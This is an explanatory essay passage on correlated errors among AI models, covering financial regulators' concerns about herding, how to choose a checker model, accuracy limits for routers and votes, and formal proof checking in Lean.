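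### Correlated models in finance

In financial markets, similar decisions can be harmful even if each one is sensible. A fund that sells a falling asset may be protecting itself, but if many funds sell at once, the price falls further and forces others to sell. Funds that use similar models are more likely to sell together.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that AI-based traders could take increasingly similar positions because they use the same models or data, or models with similar designs. It also warns that lenders and insurers relying on the same flawed component could misjudge the same risks, and compares this to the 2008 financial crisis, when many institutions mispriced risk together. It adds that AI could also reduce correlation by helping investment managers tailor their products to individual clients.

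The Bank of England mainly proposes monitoring, through surveys of firms, information from supervisors and a forum with industry. It may later add incident reports and simulations of stress across the whole system. If AI makes trading more correlated, regulators may need to adjust their work on borrowing by hedge funds and other non-banks. Some suppliers of data and AI models could also come under the UK's rules for "critical third parties", outside companies whose failure could threaten the financial system.

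A year later, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and said it was already running simulations, including tests of herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, raised the same concern in June 2026. Its *Progress and peril* calls for supervisors to better understand how market participants use AI, so that they can spot correlated exposures, herding and possible collusion between algorithms. It also calls for cyber resilience rules to reflect the financial system's dependence on a few technology providers. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025) ranks the use of similar models third among the features of AI that could worsen systemic risk, behind the difficulty of monitoring AI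 and the small number of providers. None of these documents proposes a limit on how many firms may use the same model.

### Choosing a checker

Someone choosing a model to check another model's work should test both on a sample with known answers and count the false claims that both accept, because using a different vendor doesn't reliably mean the errors will differ. The sample should resemble the material the checker will review. It should also include true claims, because a useless checker that rejected everything would still catch every error.

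The sample also has to be fairly large. If two models both accept the same 9 of 200 false claims, their true rate of false agreement could plausibly be from 2 to 8 percent. With 45 out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 3 to 6 percent.

The formula that Gorbett and colleagues use for false agreement lets us compare a more accurate checker with one that differs more from the model it checks. For example, the model being checked might accept 10 percent of false claims.

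| Checker | Checker's error rate | Error correlation | False claims both accept | Share of the model's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| More different | 10% | 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| More accurate | 5% | 0.3 | 2.5% | 75% |
| More accurate but more similar | 5% | 0.5 | 3.8% | 62% |

Halving the checker's error rate helps slightly more than lowering the correlation by 0.1, about the reduction achieved by switching model families in the probe tests. But the last row shows that a more accurate checker can be no improvement if its errors are more like those of the model it checks. This is a realistic concern because more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

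Chen found a similar tradeoff in voting. Across all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard benchmark, and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix. Weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. When models were similarly accurate, three different models beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points, with an error correlation of 0.42 instead of 0.80. On a set of math problems where the different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

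### When every model is wrong

Adding models can't help with a question that all of them get wrong, as long as the system has to choose one of their answers. Chen uses this fact to set a limit on three common ways of combining models. A router sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, a vote picks the most popular answer, and a cascade starts with a cheap model and moves to a stronger one if the first seems unsure. For all three:

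highest possible accuracy = 1 − share of questions that every model gets wrong

| Task | Models | Questions | Best single model | Every model wrong | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Multiple-choice science | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0% | 100% |

On the math problems, even a perfect router could therefore gain at most 11.2 points over the best model. This limit is uncertain because it depends on only 17 problems that every model missed, and the true share of such problems could be from 3 to 8 percent. Errors in the answer key could also make the limit appear too low. On the science questions, the limit of 100 percent is too high because it counts lucky guesses as correct answers.

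Real routers fall far short of a perfect one. On the easier mix of benchmarks, a perfect router would have beaten the best of 15 models by 4.4 points. Chen trained three routers. The simplest achieved 9 percent of this gain, which was not clearly different from zero, and the two more sophisticated ones did worse than the best single model. When GPT-5-mini acted as the router, it sent every question to the same model.

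As with the panel of nine judges, the average correlation isn't enough to work out how often every model is wrong, and neither is the correlation for each pair. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as chance predicts, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If the questions fall into four equal groups, all three models might miss the first group, while a different model misses each of the others alone. All three are then wrong on a quarter of the questions. Alternatively, no model might miss the first group, while a different pair misses each of the others. The three are then never all wrong at once.

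Chen's statistical models used the correlations between the 67 models to predict that all 67 would fail together on 2.1 to 2.3 percent of the math problems, less than half the actual rate. The underestimate grew as more models were added to the pool. A company considering a router or a panel should therefore count the questions that every model misses in a graded sample, which costs nothing extra if the answers are already graded.

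### Different evidence and tools

Chen's limit doesn't apply to a system that can produce an answer none of the models gave. One way to build such a system is to give the checker new evidence. A model that checks a medical claim against the original trial report relies less on its training, and a model that runs a program can detect a failure it would have missed by reading the code. Similarly, a second employer learns more about an applicant by asking for a work sample than by reusing the applicant's stored game results.

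A tool helps only if it addresses the likely error. A calculator wouldn't have helped the four models that all set up the synchrocyclotron problem in the same wrong way, but a textbook with a similar worked example might have. Two checkers that search the web separately may find the same page, and a phrase like "vegetative electron microscopy" could then mislead both, so it is better to give them different sources.

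Mathematics allows a stricter check. In a language such as Lean, an author writes a proof in a form that a computer can test. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. The kernel isn't trained on text, so it can't share a language model's misconceptions, even if that model wrote the whole proof. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough for experts to examine, and other programs can recheck the proof.

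The larger risk is that the computer checks a correct proof of the wrong statement. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is whether there are infinitely many whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* for which *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!. Both *a* and *b* must be at least a certain fraction of *n*, and their sum must exceed *n* by more than a multiple of log *n*. Read literally, the problem has a trivial answer, because the two expressions are identical when *a* equals *n*. The version that the AI systems proved also requires *a* and *b* to be well below *n*, which rules out this case.

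Lean would also have accepted a proof of the trivial version. Asking several language models whether a formal statement matches the original question reintroduces the risk of shared errors, because they may all misread the question in the same way. Someone who understands the problem still has to read the statement and try simple cases, such as *a* = *n*. That is usually much less work than checking the proof, because the statement may be only a few lines long.
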